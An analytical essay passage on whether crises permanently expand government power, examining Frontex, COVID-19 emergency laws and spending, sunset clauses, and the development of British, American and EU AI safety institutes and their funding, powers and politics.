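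In 2010, Sarah Léonard examined whether Frontex's practices securitize migration. She counted an activity as securitizing if governments usually reserve it for accepted security threats, such as an invasion or drug trafficking, or if it is out of the ordinary for the issue. All six of Frontex's main activities met this standard, including joint patrols, training and risk analysis. Her approach can detect securitization even when nobody makes alarming speeches, but the standard is very easy to meet. Almost anything a border agency does resembles what police or soldiers do, and the same patrol may both intercept a boat and rescue its passengers.

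These studies were published too early to test their explanations against Frontex's fastest growth. The routine version explains why the agency kept expanding in quiet years, but it would also predict fairly smooth growth, whereas the budget was flat from 2010 to 2014. It took the arrivals of 2015 and the political alarm about them to produce the large laws. The two versions explain the growth better together. The alarm got a law through in 2016, and the growing agency then supplied the risk reports that supported the next increase.

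Frontex's reports changed their emphasis as crossings fell. Its *Risk Analysis for 2020* (2020) recorded the fewest crossings since 2013, but the foreword described the need for the standing corps as "even more urgent" and mentioned pandemics and hybrid threats (hostile acts short of war, such as a government pushing migrants across a neighbour's border). An agency that wants a larger budget would write in much this way, and Statewatch's *Frontex uses border capacity review to argue its own value* (2026) makes that accusation about a more recent assessment. But Belarus did push migrants towards Poland, Lithuania and Latvia in 2021, so the warning about hybrid threats had some basis.

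### Who has to be convinced

Critics of the 1998 theory have long complained that it does not make clear who the audience is or how to tell when it has accepted a claim. For Frontex, the audience could be voters, national ministers or members of the European Parliament. In the EU's Eurobarometer surveys, the share of people naming immigration as one of the two most important issues facing the EU fell from 58% in autumn 2015 to 34% in autumn 2019, so voters' alarm was fading just as the agency got its largest increase in powers. Legislators accepted the measure, but they may have voted for it because they thought it efficient, or in return for something else.

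Officials who present migration as a threat may also be responding to their audience's demands. Magnus Brunner, the EU's migration commissioner, said in October 2026 that member states had asked for the huge expansion of Frontex, according to The Brussels Times. Tineke Strik, a Green member of the European Parliament, accused the Commission of pandering to populists and the far right. They disagree about whether the plan is good, but both imply that the Commission is responding to demand. That would make voter-demand theories as relevant to Frontex's growth as securitization.

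A more serious weakness of the theory is that it offers little help in judging whether a threat is real. Buzan and his colleagues deliberately left this question aside because they wanted to explain how an issue becomes a security matter whether or not it is dangerous. But the ratchet account depends on comparing powers with the danger, so testing it requires judging whether the threat is real. In 2015 the Greek islands could not house the people who landed there, which was a real emergency even if the survival of the EU was never in doubt. The political theorist Rita Floyd has tried to fill the gap with a theory that securitization is morally justified only if, among other conditions, the threat exists.

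### Choosing what kind of crisis it is

Higgs mostly starts from the crisis and asks what governments do next. Securitization theory covers an earlier step, in which people decide what the crisis is. Renaming an institution can be part of this step, as when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The definition of the crisis affects the ratchet because it largely determines which powers a government acquires, and therefore which can outlast the emergency.

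In 2015 the EU treated the arrivals both as a problem of sharing refugees fairly and as a problem of weak borders. It planned for governments to move 160,000 asylum seekers out of Italy and Greece to address the first problem, and for a stronger Frontex to address the second. The relocation scheme ended in 2017 after moving fewer than 35,000 people, partly because Hungary and Poland refused to take any, while the stronger border agency became permanent.

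The number of people arriving does not by itself determine whether governments present migration as a threat. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and by the end of the year Frontex had reported roughly 13 million crossings into the EU by people fleeing the war and others, including repeat journeys. This was far more than in 2015, but within days of the invasion EU governments agreed to let Ukrainians live and work in the EU without applying for asylum individually. Few leaders described them as a threat. The two cases differed in other ways, since Ukrainians could already enter without a visa and most of the refugees were women and children. Even so, the response in 2022 shows that governments can treat a very large movement of people as something to organise.

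Wæver used the term desecuritization for the reverse process, in which an issue returns to ordinary political bargaining. Under the 1998 theory, migration would be desecuritized once officials stopped presenting it as a threat to survival and governments gave up the exceptional measures. Bigo and Huysmans would also look for changes in daily work, such as moving asylum cases from police to civilian offices or closing police access to asylum seekers' fingerprints. Frontex stopped collecting asylum figures in July 2019 only to avoid duplicating the work of the EU's asylum agency, and it kept using that agency's figures, so this was not a change of that kind.

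## COVID-19 powers and spending after the emergency

In the first half of 2020, about a hundred governments declared a state of emergency over COVID-19. Because so many countries took similar powers against the same danger, the pandemic allows better comparisons than most crises. By 2023, nearly all of these governments had stopped ordering people to stay at home, but some had moved emergency measures into permanent law or found a new reason to keep them. In more than half of American states, by contrast, legislators left health officials with less authority than before the pandemic.

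### Britain's Coronavirus Act

The UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020. Under a sunset clause, its temporary powers would expire after two years unless renewed, and the House of Commons reviewed them every six months. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Two Monthly Report on the status on the non-devolved provisions* (2022), ministers ended 20 of the provisions early and let most of the rest lapse in March 2022. They extended five for up to six months. By late September none of the temporary powers under the British government's control remained, according to the final *Coronavirus Act report* (2022).

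Vaccines had made COVID-19 much less deadly by the time the powers lapsed, although official surveys estimated that a record 4.9 million people in the United Kingdom were infected that week. Ministers also had political reasons to let the powers lapse. In December 2021, about 100 Conservative MPs had voted against their own government's plan for COVID passes.

The measures that survived were mostly convenient ones. Courts were holding about 7,000 remote hearings a week in June 2022, and Parliament made the rules for them permanent. It also let coroners keep investigating COVID-19 deaths without a jury, initially for two more years, because officials had estimated that the normal rule would require 25,000 extra jury inquests. Both changes saved work for courts with long backlogs.

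Ministers kept their main power to impose lockdowns in England when the Coronavirus Act ended. They had relied mainly on a 1984 public health law, which Parliament strengthened in 2008 and which has no expiry date. The lockdown rules are gone, but a health secretary could issue new ones under the same law. Scotland had no equivalent before the pandemic, but in 2022 the Scottish Parliament gave its ministers similar powers permanently.

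### Title 42 at the American border

A 1944 provision of Title 42, the public health section of U.S. federal law, lets officials bar people from the country to keep out a contagious disease. In March 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used it to let border officials expel migrants without hearing their asylum claims. Expulsions took about 15 minutes on average. The Migration Policy Institute's *Title 42 Postmortem* counts more than 2.96 million expulsions by May 2023, though officials expelled many people more than once.

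Before the pandemic, some members of the Trump administration wanted to use the law this way, but cabinet secretaries resisted because there was no health justification. After COVID-19 provided one, the CDC issued a 30-day order, extended it for a second month, and then extended it indefinitely, according to CBS News. During his presidential campaign, Joe Biden promised to end the policy, but his administration carried out more expulsions than Trump's.

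In April 2022 the CDC found that the expulsions no longer had a public health basis. Republican-led states then persuaded a federal judge in Louisiana to stop the government from ending them, CBS News reported. Many of these states had already dropped their own pandemic restrictions, so they probably wanted to keep the order for border control. It did not work very well for that purpose, because expelled migrants faced no further penalty and often tried to cross again. Among people the Border Patrol caught, the share who had already been caught within the previous year rose from 7% in 2019 to 27% in 2021.

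The expulsions stopped on 11 May 2023, when the federal public health emergency expired. Congress had ended a separate national emergency by resolution a month earlier. Biden opposed the resolution but signed it, although the House had passed it 229–197, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

The 1944 law remained in force, and in May 2026 the CDC used it against an Ebola outbreak in central Africa, barring most foreigners who had been in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. Four days later the government extended the ban to permanent residents (green-card holders), whom the rules had exempted even during COVID-19. According to the Federal Register's *Order Under Sections 362 and 365 of the Public Health Service Act* (2026), three members of the public asked officials to screen and monitor these residents on their return, as they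 do citizens. Officials replied that the question was outside the order's scope.

This use is much closer to the law's purpose. Confirmed cases in Congo more than doubled in about four weeks, to 1,873 by 12 July, and there was no widely approved vaccine for this strain. The repeated 30-day renewals therefore responded to a continuing danger. The change affecting green-card holders is harder to classify. It was due to lapse on 27 November, but the CDC extended it for six months even though it acknowledged that Uganda had contained its outbreak, according to Prokerala's *US extends health entry rule for green-card holders* (2026). Whether the change is a ratchet depends on whether the exemption returns when the outbreak ends.

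### Hungary's state of danger

Hungary's government ruled by decree for most of six years. In March 2020 Prime Minister Viktor Orbán declared a state of danger over COVID-19, which let his government override acts of parliament. Apart from a few months in 2020, it stayed in force until Orbán replaced it with one based on the war in Ukraine. In May 2022 his party amended the constitution to also allow a state of danger over a war in a neighbouring country, and he declared one at once.

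Many of the later decrees had no obvious connection to the war. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) lists one that stopped banks from removing cash machines and another that gave the justice minister access to a criminal investigation into a youth detention centre. In February 2026 the government ordered courts to drop cases about a levy on local councils, including one brought by Budapest, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026).

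Hungary had the safeguards that constitutional lawyers usually recommend, including expiry dates and a requirement for parliament's approval. They did little to restrain the government because Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats. The Constitutional Court also did little. It considered 24 cases about emergency measures in 2025 without ruling on the substance of any, rejecting nine on formal grounds and dropping 15 because the government had already repealed the measure. In May 2026 the court did strike down part of the decree on council lawsuits, but by then Orbán had lost an election.

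The state of danger ended on 13 May 2026, a month after that election. The incoming prime minister, Péter Magyar, had asked to extend it to the end of the month, because at least 160 decrees would otherwise lapse overnight. Orbán's government refused, so the new parliament used its first sitting to turn emergency decrees into ordinary law, as reported in Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026). The measures it kept include a cap on petrol prices and limits on shops' profit margins. Ending the caps would have raised prices in the new government's first week.

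Magyar also kept a separate migration emergency, in force since 2016. In September he extended it to the end of the year, citing the crisis in Ceuta as a warning, according to infoGyőr's *Magyar Péter* (2026). Human Rights Watch objects in *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) that the conditions that could justify it do not exist. A change of government ended rule by decree, which no court or expiry date had done, but the emergency aimed at foreigners remained in force.

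### The backlash against health officials

Many US states cut back some of the powers that governments had used to fight the pandemic. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws permanently weakening public health powers, according to Kaiser Health News. A Washington Post analysis in March 2023 put the number at 30 or more, nearly all with Republican legislatures.

| State | What changed |
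|---|---|
| Ohio | Legislators can cancel health orders, and an emergency ends after 90 days unless they extend it. |
| Pennsylvania | Voters amended the constitution to end disaster declarations after 21 days unless legislators extend them. |
| North Dakota | State officials cannot order people to wear masks. |
| Montana | Elected officials can overrule local health boards, and most employers cannot require vaccination. |

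Many Americans became less willing to accept emergency controls after living under them, whereas Higgs expected such experience to make people more willing. The reaction fits better with Goldsmith and Sunstein's idea that people learn from past excesses. But experience alone does not seem to explain it, because states run by Democrats did not react in the same way, even though their restrictions were often stricter and lasted longer. Party loyalty and beliefs about government seem to have determined what people learned.

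Not all these laws made government smaller. Ohio and Pennsylvania mostly moved power from governors and health officials to legislators. Montana's law restricts what private employers may ask of their staff, which extends the government's authority by Higgs's definition.

The backlash reached the federal government in 2025, when the CDC lost about a quarter of its staff. In August, less than a month after Susan Monarez became the agency's director, the administration dismissed her following a dispute with the health secretary over vaccine policy. The CDC could still use its 1944 power against Ebola the following year, so its authority over travellers was growing even as it lost staff.

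### Public spending since 2019

Public spending rose sharply in 2020, then fell quickly, but not to its earlier level. The rounded figures below come from the British and American budget offices and Eurostat. The British figures are for financial years, and the American figures exclude state and local governments.

| Country | Before (2019) | During (2020) | Latest (2024 or 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
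| Britain | 40% of GDP | 53% | 45% |
| United States (federal) | 21% | 31% | 23% |
| Germany | 45% | 51% | 50% |
| Sweden | 49% | 52% | 50% |

The largest emergency programmes ended. Britain's furlough scheme, which paid part of the wages of people who could not work, supported 11.7 million jobs, cost about £70 billion and closed in September 2021. In the United States, Congress temporarily raised the tax credit for parents, and by the end of 2021 monthly payments were reaching the families of about 60 million children. The increase expired that December because its supporters could not find a fiftieth vote in the Senate to extend it.

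Policy feedback theory suggests that parents would defend such a valuable benefit, but they had received the monthly payments for only six months. They may not have had time to organise or to plan around the money.

The rise in American federal spending since 2019 owes more to interest than to surviving pandemic programmes. The cost of interest depends on how much a government owes and the average rate it pays:

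interest (% of GDP) = debt (% of GDP) × average interest rate

2019: 79% × 2.3% = 1.8%

2025: 100% × 3.2% = 3.2%

At the old interest rate, interest on the larger debt would have been 2.3% of GDP. Extra borrowing accounts for about 0.5 points of the 1.4-point increase, and higher rates account for the rest. Some of that borrowing would have happened without the pandemic. In January 2020, before the pandemic reached the United States, the Congressional Budget Office already expected debt to reach 98% of GDP by 2030.

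The same forecast can serve as a counterfactual for total federal spending, which it projected would rise from 21% of GDP in 2020 to 23.4% in 2030, largely because of ageing and interest. That path implies about 22% in 2025, and the actual figure was about one percentage point higher. Interest was above its forecast path by about the same amount, so there is no sign of a ratchet in the rest of the budget. Defence spending fell slightly as a share of GDP over the period.

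The gap is larger in Britain, where spending in 2024–25 was about 4 percentage points of GDP above the roughly 41% that the budget office had forecast in March 2020. Higher debt interest accounts for a little under 2 points of the rise since 2019, partly because payments on about a quarter of government debt were linked to inflation. Defence accounts for only about a fifth of a point. Much of the rest went on health care and on benefits for sick and disabled people.

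COVID-19 may have caused some of the rise in British claims for sickness and disability benefits by damaging people's health and lengthening hospital waiting lists. But in 2024 the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research group, found that most similar countries had seen little or no comparable rise. Those countries went through the same pandemic, so something particular to Britain must explain part of the increase.

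British taxes have also risen, as the displacement effect would predict, but there is little evidence that the pandemic made people more willing to pay them. Ministers raised much of the money by freezing the income thresholds for higher tax rates, so inflation pushed more people above them. Ministers would have had less need for such an inconspicuous method if they believed voters had come to accept higher taxes.

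Weak economic growth explains much of the rise in Germany's government spending as a share of GDP. The economy was hardly larger in 2025 than in 2019, while pension and health costs kept growing and the war in Ukraine led the government to spend more on defence. Sweden's share is within about a percentage point of its 2019 level.

### States of emergency and democracy

Emergency powers can also damage the institutions that are supposed to end them. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline while under a state of emergency. That increase is relative to a low starting point. For example, if 4 in every 100 democracies would decline in an ordinary year, about 7 in 100 would decline in a year under an emergency.

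It is also hard to tell whether emergency powers cause democratic decline or follow from it. A leader who already wants to weaken parliament has more reason to declare an emergency, and the crisis itself may do damage. For example, V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that measures democracy, had stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy before Orbán's first pandemic decree. Six years of emergency powers probably helped him govern, but they cannot have caused the decline that came before them, and he still lost an election.

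About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency rules. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers*, Christian Bjørnskov and the economist Stefan Voigt compared how countries with different rules coped with natural disasters. Where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, more people died in disasters of similar severity. They had expected the opposite, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. But countries that expect trouble may write stronger emergency powers into their constitutions, so the powers may not have caused the deaths.

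During the pandemic, V-Dem recorded where governments broke international standards, for instance by censoring the press or setting no time limit on their powers. In 2020 it found major violations in 9 democracies and moderate ones in 23, while most democracies had few or none. Researchers on the project compared 144 countries and found no sign that countries whose governments broke the standards had fewer deaths. Reported deaths are unreliable in many autocracies, but hidden deaths would make those governments look more successful than they were, so the finding probably still holds.

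### How well sunset clauses worked

A sunset clause requires a law's supporters to win a majority to keep it, rather than requiring its opponents to win one to repeal it. The American tax credit expired because its supporters were one vote short of renewing it. In Hungary, sunset clauses made no difference because the government always had the votes to extend its powers.

In Britain the sunset clause worked mainly as a deadline for ministers. MPs approved the first two renewals by 330 to 24 and 484 to 76. They had to accept or reject the temporary powers as a package, so an MP could vote against one power only by also voting against sick pay and extra nurses. One power let police detain people who might be infectious. It stayed in force until December 2021, even though prosecutors reviewed the charges brought under it and found that every one was wrong. Still, the two-year limit forced ministers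 to justify each power they wanted to keep, and they asked to keep only five.

Governments have often kept emergency powers past their expiry date by moving them into another law. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. It ended in 2017, after parliament had written weaker versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary law. These also had an expiry date, but parliament made them permanent in 2021.

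The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, has a more mixed record. Sixteen of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two, usually with little change. But in 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of the two to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, Congress let both lapse briefly, then renewed them with a ban on the bulk collection. Both expired in March 2020 because the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on terms. Without an expiry date, the same disagreement would have left the powers in force.

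The pandemic cases suggest that expiry dates work best when a power burdens many voters and the government gains little from keeping it. Lockdowns disrupted almost everyone's life and were expensive for the government, so most would probably have ended even without a sunset clause. Title 42 burdened people who could not vote, and it ended only when another emergency expired. Remote hearings stayed because judges and officials found them useful, which is a good reason to keep a measure if it is properly debated. Hungary's new parliament had only five days to decide which of some 160 decrees to keep.

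## Government AI safety institutes since 2023

Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in November 2023, and the European Union set up its AI Office a few months later. All three governments feared that the most capable AI models might soon, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or act outside human control. Britain's institute has grown quickly but has no legal powers. The American one has stayed tiny and now reports informally to the White House. The EU's office can fine companies and order them to withdraw a model. Since all three governments faced the same danger, it cannot alone explain why the bodies have developed so differently.

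### Britain's institute

In April 2023 the British government promised an initial £100 million for a taskforce on the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived that June, the science department had one AI researcher. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, and by the following May it had more than 30 researchers. In October 2026 the AI minister said it had over a hundred technical experts (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

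The institute tests new models, often before companies release them, but no law entitles it to see a model or stop a release, so it depends on the companies' cooperation. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading model in Britain, which a lawyer quoted in the article thought was an overstatement. Within weeks, however, Narayan gave a speech promising to legislate wherever necessary. He compared the government's task to the creation of the factory inspectorate in 1833, whose four inspectors, unlike the institute's hundred experts, had laws to enforce.

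In February 2025 ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They added a team to study criminal uses of AI and announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than the new name suggested, because *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's founding paper, had already put both safety and security in the institute's scope.

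The institute has taken on more work since then. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it is helping to plan how Britain would respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It is also drafting international standards. Most of this work fits the institute's original remit, since the founding paper already expected the institute's evidence to support international rules. Emergency planning is the clearest addition to that remit.

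In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute had been spending roughly £60 million a year. The new money would increase its annual budget by about two-thirds if spread over three years, or triple it if spent in one.

A month later the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. They thought AI might soon improve itself without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their conclusion that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, although they remained "highly uncertain". Burnham had the letter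 published and told MPs the same day that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

### The American center

The American institute has had three names. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match the president's preferred term for AI.

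Congress gave the center up to $10 million for 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts this at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although the American economy is roughly eight times as large. The comparison exaggerates the gap in government effort, because American intelligence agencies and national laboratories also work on AI risks.

In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to make the center permanent, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it after conceding that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. The bill would also rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

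The center has struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, though an official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the standards agency has filled in since. By August members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its test results. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

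The government has also given up its only compulsory power over testing. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. President Trump cancelled the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025.

Compulsory review nearly came back. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes reports in May 2026 that the White House was considering having security agencies examine new models before release. The apparent reason was Anthropic's Mythos, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order Trump signed in June made such reviews voluntary.

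### The EU's AI Office

The EU would have regulated AI even without the alarm of 2023. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. But the original proposal mostly covered particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT's release, legislators added the main rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and made a new AI Office inside the Commission responsible for enforcing them.

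Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand information from the companies behind these models, test the models itself and order changes. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide sales, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The office has had these powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

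Meanwhile, the EU has delayed many of the act's other duties. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027. Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed to comply were late. The proposal for the delay would also have put the AI Office in charge of more AI products, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The same package can therefore widen an agency's remit and relax the rules for companies.

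| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £60 million a year, plus £120 million | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Legal powers | None of its own | None of its own | Can demand information, restrict models and impose fines |
| Change in remit | More security work and planning for incidents | More emphasis on innovation, closer to the White House | May supervise more products |
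| Expiry | No date, but ministers could close it | No date, but the administration could close it | No date; review due in 2028 |

The act requires the Commission to consider, in its 2028 review, whether its own AI Office has enough powers and whether to upgrade it and give it more resources. The office will carry on as before if nobody acts on the review, whereas under a sunset clause it would close unless lawmakers renewed it.

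### What each theory predicts

Each explanation of government growth implies something different about how these bodies should develop:

| Theory | Budget | Legal powers | Remit | Expiry | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis ratchet (Higgs) | Jumps with the alarm and falls only partway | Grow most in a crisis | Wider after each crisis | None, or postponed | Fits the EU's powers; the danger has not yet fallen |
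| Budget-seeking (Niskanen) | As large as legislators will accept | Welcome if they bring money | Any work that brings money | Agency resists closure | Fits British growth but not the American budget |
| Reputation (Carpenter) | Grows with trust | Go to trusted agencies | Work it does well, but not work likely to embarrass it | Hard to close while trusted | Fits Britain better than the United States |
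| Policy feedback | Beneficiaries defend it | Last once firms have adapted | Follows beneficiaries' needs | Beneficiaries prevent it | Companies lobby for it, but there are few auditors yet |
| Securitization | Jumps once an audience accepts the threat | Exceptional | Moves towards security | Lasts until the issue seems ordinary | Fits British language better than British measures |
| Voter demand | Follows public worry | Follow public worry | Covers what voters fear | Ends when worry fades | Both publics are worried, but the budgets differ greatly |

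The crisis ratchet theory fits Europe best, because legislators there were already writing a law when alarm about AI arose and could add new powers to it. The British and American governments each responded by creating an institute with no authority. The British institute has a hundred experts but has added almost nothing to the scope of government control, which is Higgs's measure of government growth.

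Obernolte's withdrawn amendment fits Niskanen's theory poorly. Legislators did not know what testing AI models should cost, but their uncertainty kept the authorised sum down instead of letting the agency overcharge them. The center also had no permanent director for most of the year, which left it badly placed to bargain for money. Britain's growth fits the theory better. However, the directors' letter came too late to be a bid for the October increase, though it may help them get the next one.

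The wording of the letter fits Carpenter's theory. Experts who want people to trust their judgement have good reason to admit uncertainty, although a budget-seeker might do the same to be believed. The institute's lack of power also protects its reputation. Unlike the FDA, it approves nothing, so the public will mostly blame the company if a model causes harm. Carpenter's theory suggests the institute's scientists might be wary of a licensing role many outsiders want them to have.

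Burnham's response was close to what securitization theory calls a securitizing move. He named a threat, said human control was at risk, and asked other countries to "draw a line in the sand". But the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the measures that followed as a Cabinet committee, proposals for international standards and an offer to test companies' models. All of these stay within the normal rules. The renaming of the American institute is also a problem for the theory, because "innovation" replaced "safety" in its name at about the time Britain chose "security".

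Voters' worries may explain why all these governments acted. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a major public concern since he took office in July. Americans are anxious too, so public worry does not explain why one institute has eight times the budget of the other. The two governments' attitudes seem to matter more.

### Companies that want a larger institute

Some of the companies under scrutiny want the institutes to grow. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan to make CAISI permanent, with secure funding and authority set by law. The government would have to evaluate the most capable models before their release. Khan (2026) examines the plan line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and finds that it would bind companies less than it first appears to.

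Under OpenAI's plan, the center could not block a release. If it missed the deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model anyway. The center's power would therefore depend largely on its budget. With too few staff, it would miss deadlines, and the compulsory evaluation would no longer constrain companies. Khan thinks a shortage of experts would be a bigger problem than a shortage of computing power, because AI companies pay experts far more than the government does. The center would also have to recruit from those companies, and the plan includes no rules on conflicts of interest.

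In return, OpenAI would have one set of rules to follow, because Congress would override state laws on the same risks. Khan points out that the override could take effect immediately, while the methods for testing the most serious risks might take years to develop. In the meantime, the state laws would no longer apply, and the federal system meant to replace them would not yet work.

Under Stigler's theory of capture, OpenAI's support would be an attempt to get a friendly regulator and slow smaller rivals. But the plan covers only the most capable models, which few small companies build. OpenAI may also believe that its technology is dangerous, even if it asks for rules that suit it. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, is harder to explain as capture because it would let the government block or reverse a release.

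Helping to design the measurements could give companies more lasting influence than the law itself. There is no agreed way to measure how close AI is to improving itself without human help. OpenAI wants the center to develop one with the companies, partly from data they supply. Khan notes that whoever defines that measure will largely define what counts as dangerous. Frontex had a similar advantage when it chose how to count irregular crossings, but here much of that advantage could go to the companies being examined.

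British AI policy already depends partly on company support. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in free use of their models to a new government biosecurity laboratory, which is separate from the institute. A government that relies on such gifts has more to lose from a quarrel with the companies that give them, though this doesn't show that either company has influenced a test.

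### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an agreement on AI safety. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The agreement is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the agreement's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

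In December the companies agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies face no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

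The design, with internal checks and an outside audit, resembles section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. This may not be an accident, because Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force behind the accord and used to chair the SEC. He led the SEC when it exempted more companies from the auditor's opinion in 2020.

Sarbanes-Oxley created a compliance industry because thousands of companies had to obey it. The accord has six signatories. If each paid its auditor $1.30 million a year, the average first-year cost of the auditor's opinion in the 2005 survey, the market would be worth $7.8 million, less than even the center's small budget. AI audits may cost far more, since the work is new and the companies are enormous, but six clients are still unlikely to support an industry that could defend the rules in Congress.

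The industry could grow if Congress made audits compulsory or other companies joined the accord. The six signatories might support a law, because their competitors can currently avoid the expense. Under OpenAI's plan, the government would also certify private assessors and give grants to new ones. Khan doubts this is necessary. There are only about five leading developers, so the government could do the assessments itself, and the assessors would not depend on fees from the companies they judge.

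Whether government staff or certified private assessors run the tests affects how long the rules last. Government testers can ask for money, but they cannot campaign as freely as a private trade association. If Congress pays for private assessors, those assessors could defend the requirement as auditors have defended section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, even after a test stopped being useful.

### Control by the president

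Recent events at the American center do not fit Niskanen's theory, in which agencies pursue their own growth and have an advantage because they know more than the politicians who fund them. The administration can replace the center's director, and the center's results no longer reach the public or, it seems, much of Congress. If the president's staff see results that legislators do not, the White House has that advantage.

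Carpenter's theory explains part of this. The center had little time to build a reputation before the administration changed, so the president risked little by taking closer control of it. The halt in publication also makes it harder for outside scientists to judge its work and come to trust it. But the theory is mainly about how agencies gain independence, and it explains less about what a president wants to do with an agency that has no independence. The FDA had a much longer record and still lost a good deal of its independence in 2025.

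In 1985, the political scientist Terry Moe argued that presidents try to control agencies because voters hold them responsible for almost everything the government does. Presidents do this by appointing loyal people and moving decisions into the White House. This explanation fits the informal reporting line well. It is also consistent with the history of the Trading with the Enemy Act, under which the president gained powers but no agency grew much.

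A center that depends on the president's favour will find it harder to report a danger he would prefer to ignore. Some people told the Associated Press that a closer link to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. As a small office deep inside the Commerce Department, it may also need the White House's help to get classified information from other agencies, but getting that help would not require it to stop publishing.

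### Too much control or too little

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, thinks the greatest danger is a government made more powerful by AI. CEI's *Misalignment by design* argues that AI makes it much cheaper to monitor and classify people, and that officials will face immense pressure to use that ability. It therefore urges suspicion when governments give safety as a reason to control AI. The institutes test models and do not monitor citizens, so this argument applies to them only if governments start using the tests for another purpose.

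According to Loesel, officials can demand concessions from a company that needs their approval to release a model. They might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberattacks and later ask why the model disagrees with government policy. His example is China, which began requiring companies to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security reviews for chatbots in 2023. Regulators then started withholding approval until the chatbots' answers were politically acceptable.

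China is good evidence that AI rules can widen quickly, but weaker evidence that they would in the United States, where courts and elections can reverse a policy. Trump ended Biden's reporting rule on his first day back in office. Loesel supports the center's voluntary tests, which he thinks can spot dangers without giving the government a veto. But a company that wants federal contracts may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request from the White House.

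Other critics think the institutes are far too weak. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Congress to turn the American center into an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department, with power to enforce safety standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger, better-funded center, arguing that companies' own reports are not enough where national security is at stake. The British directors' letter supports these critics. The directors found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and an institute without enforcement powers cannot make a company wait for better techniques.

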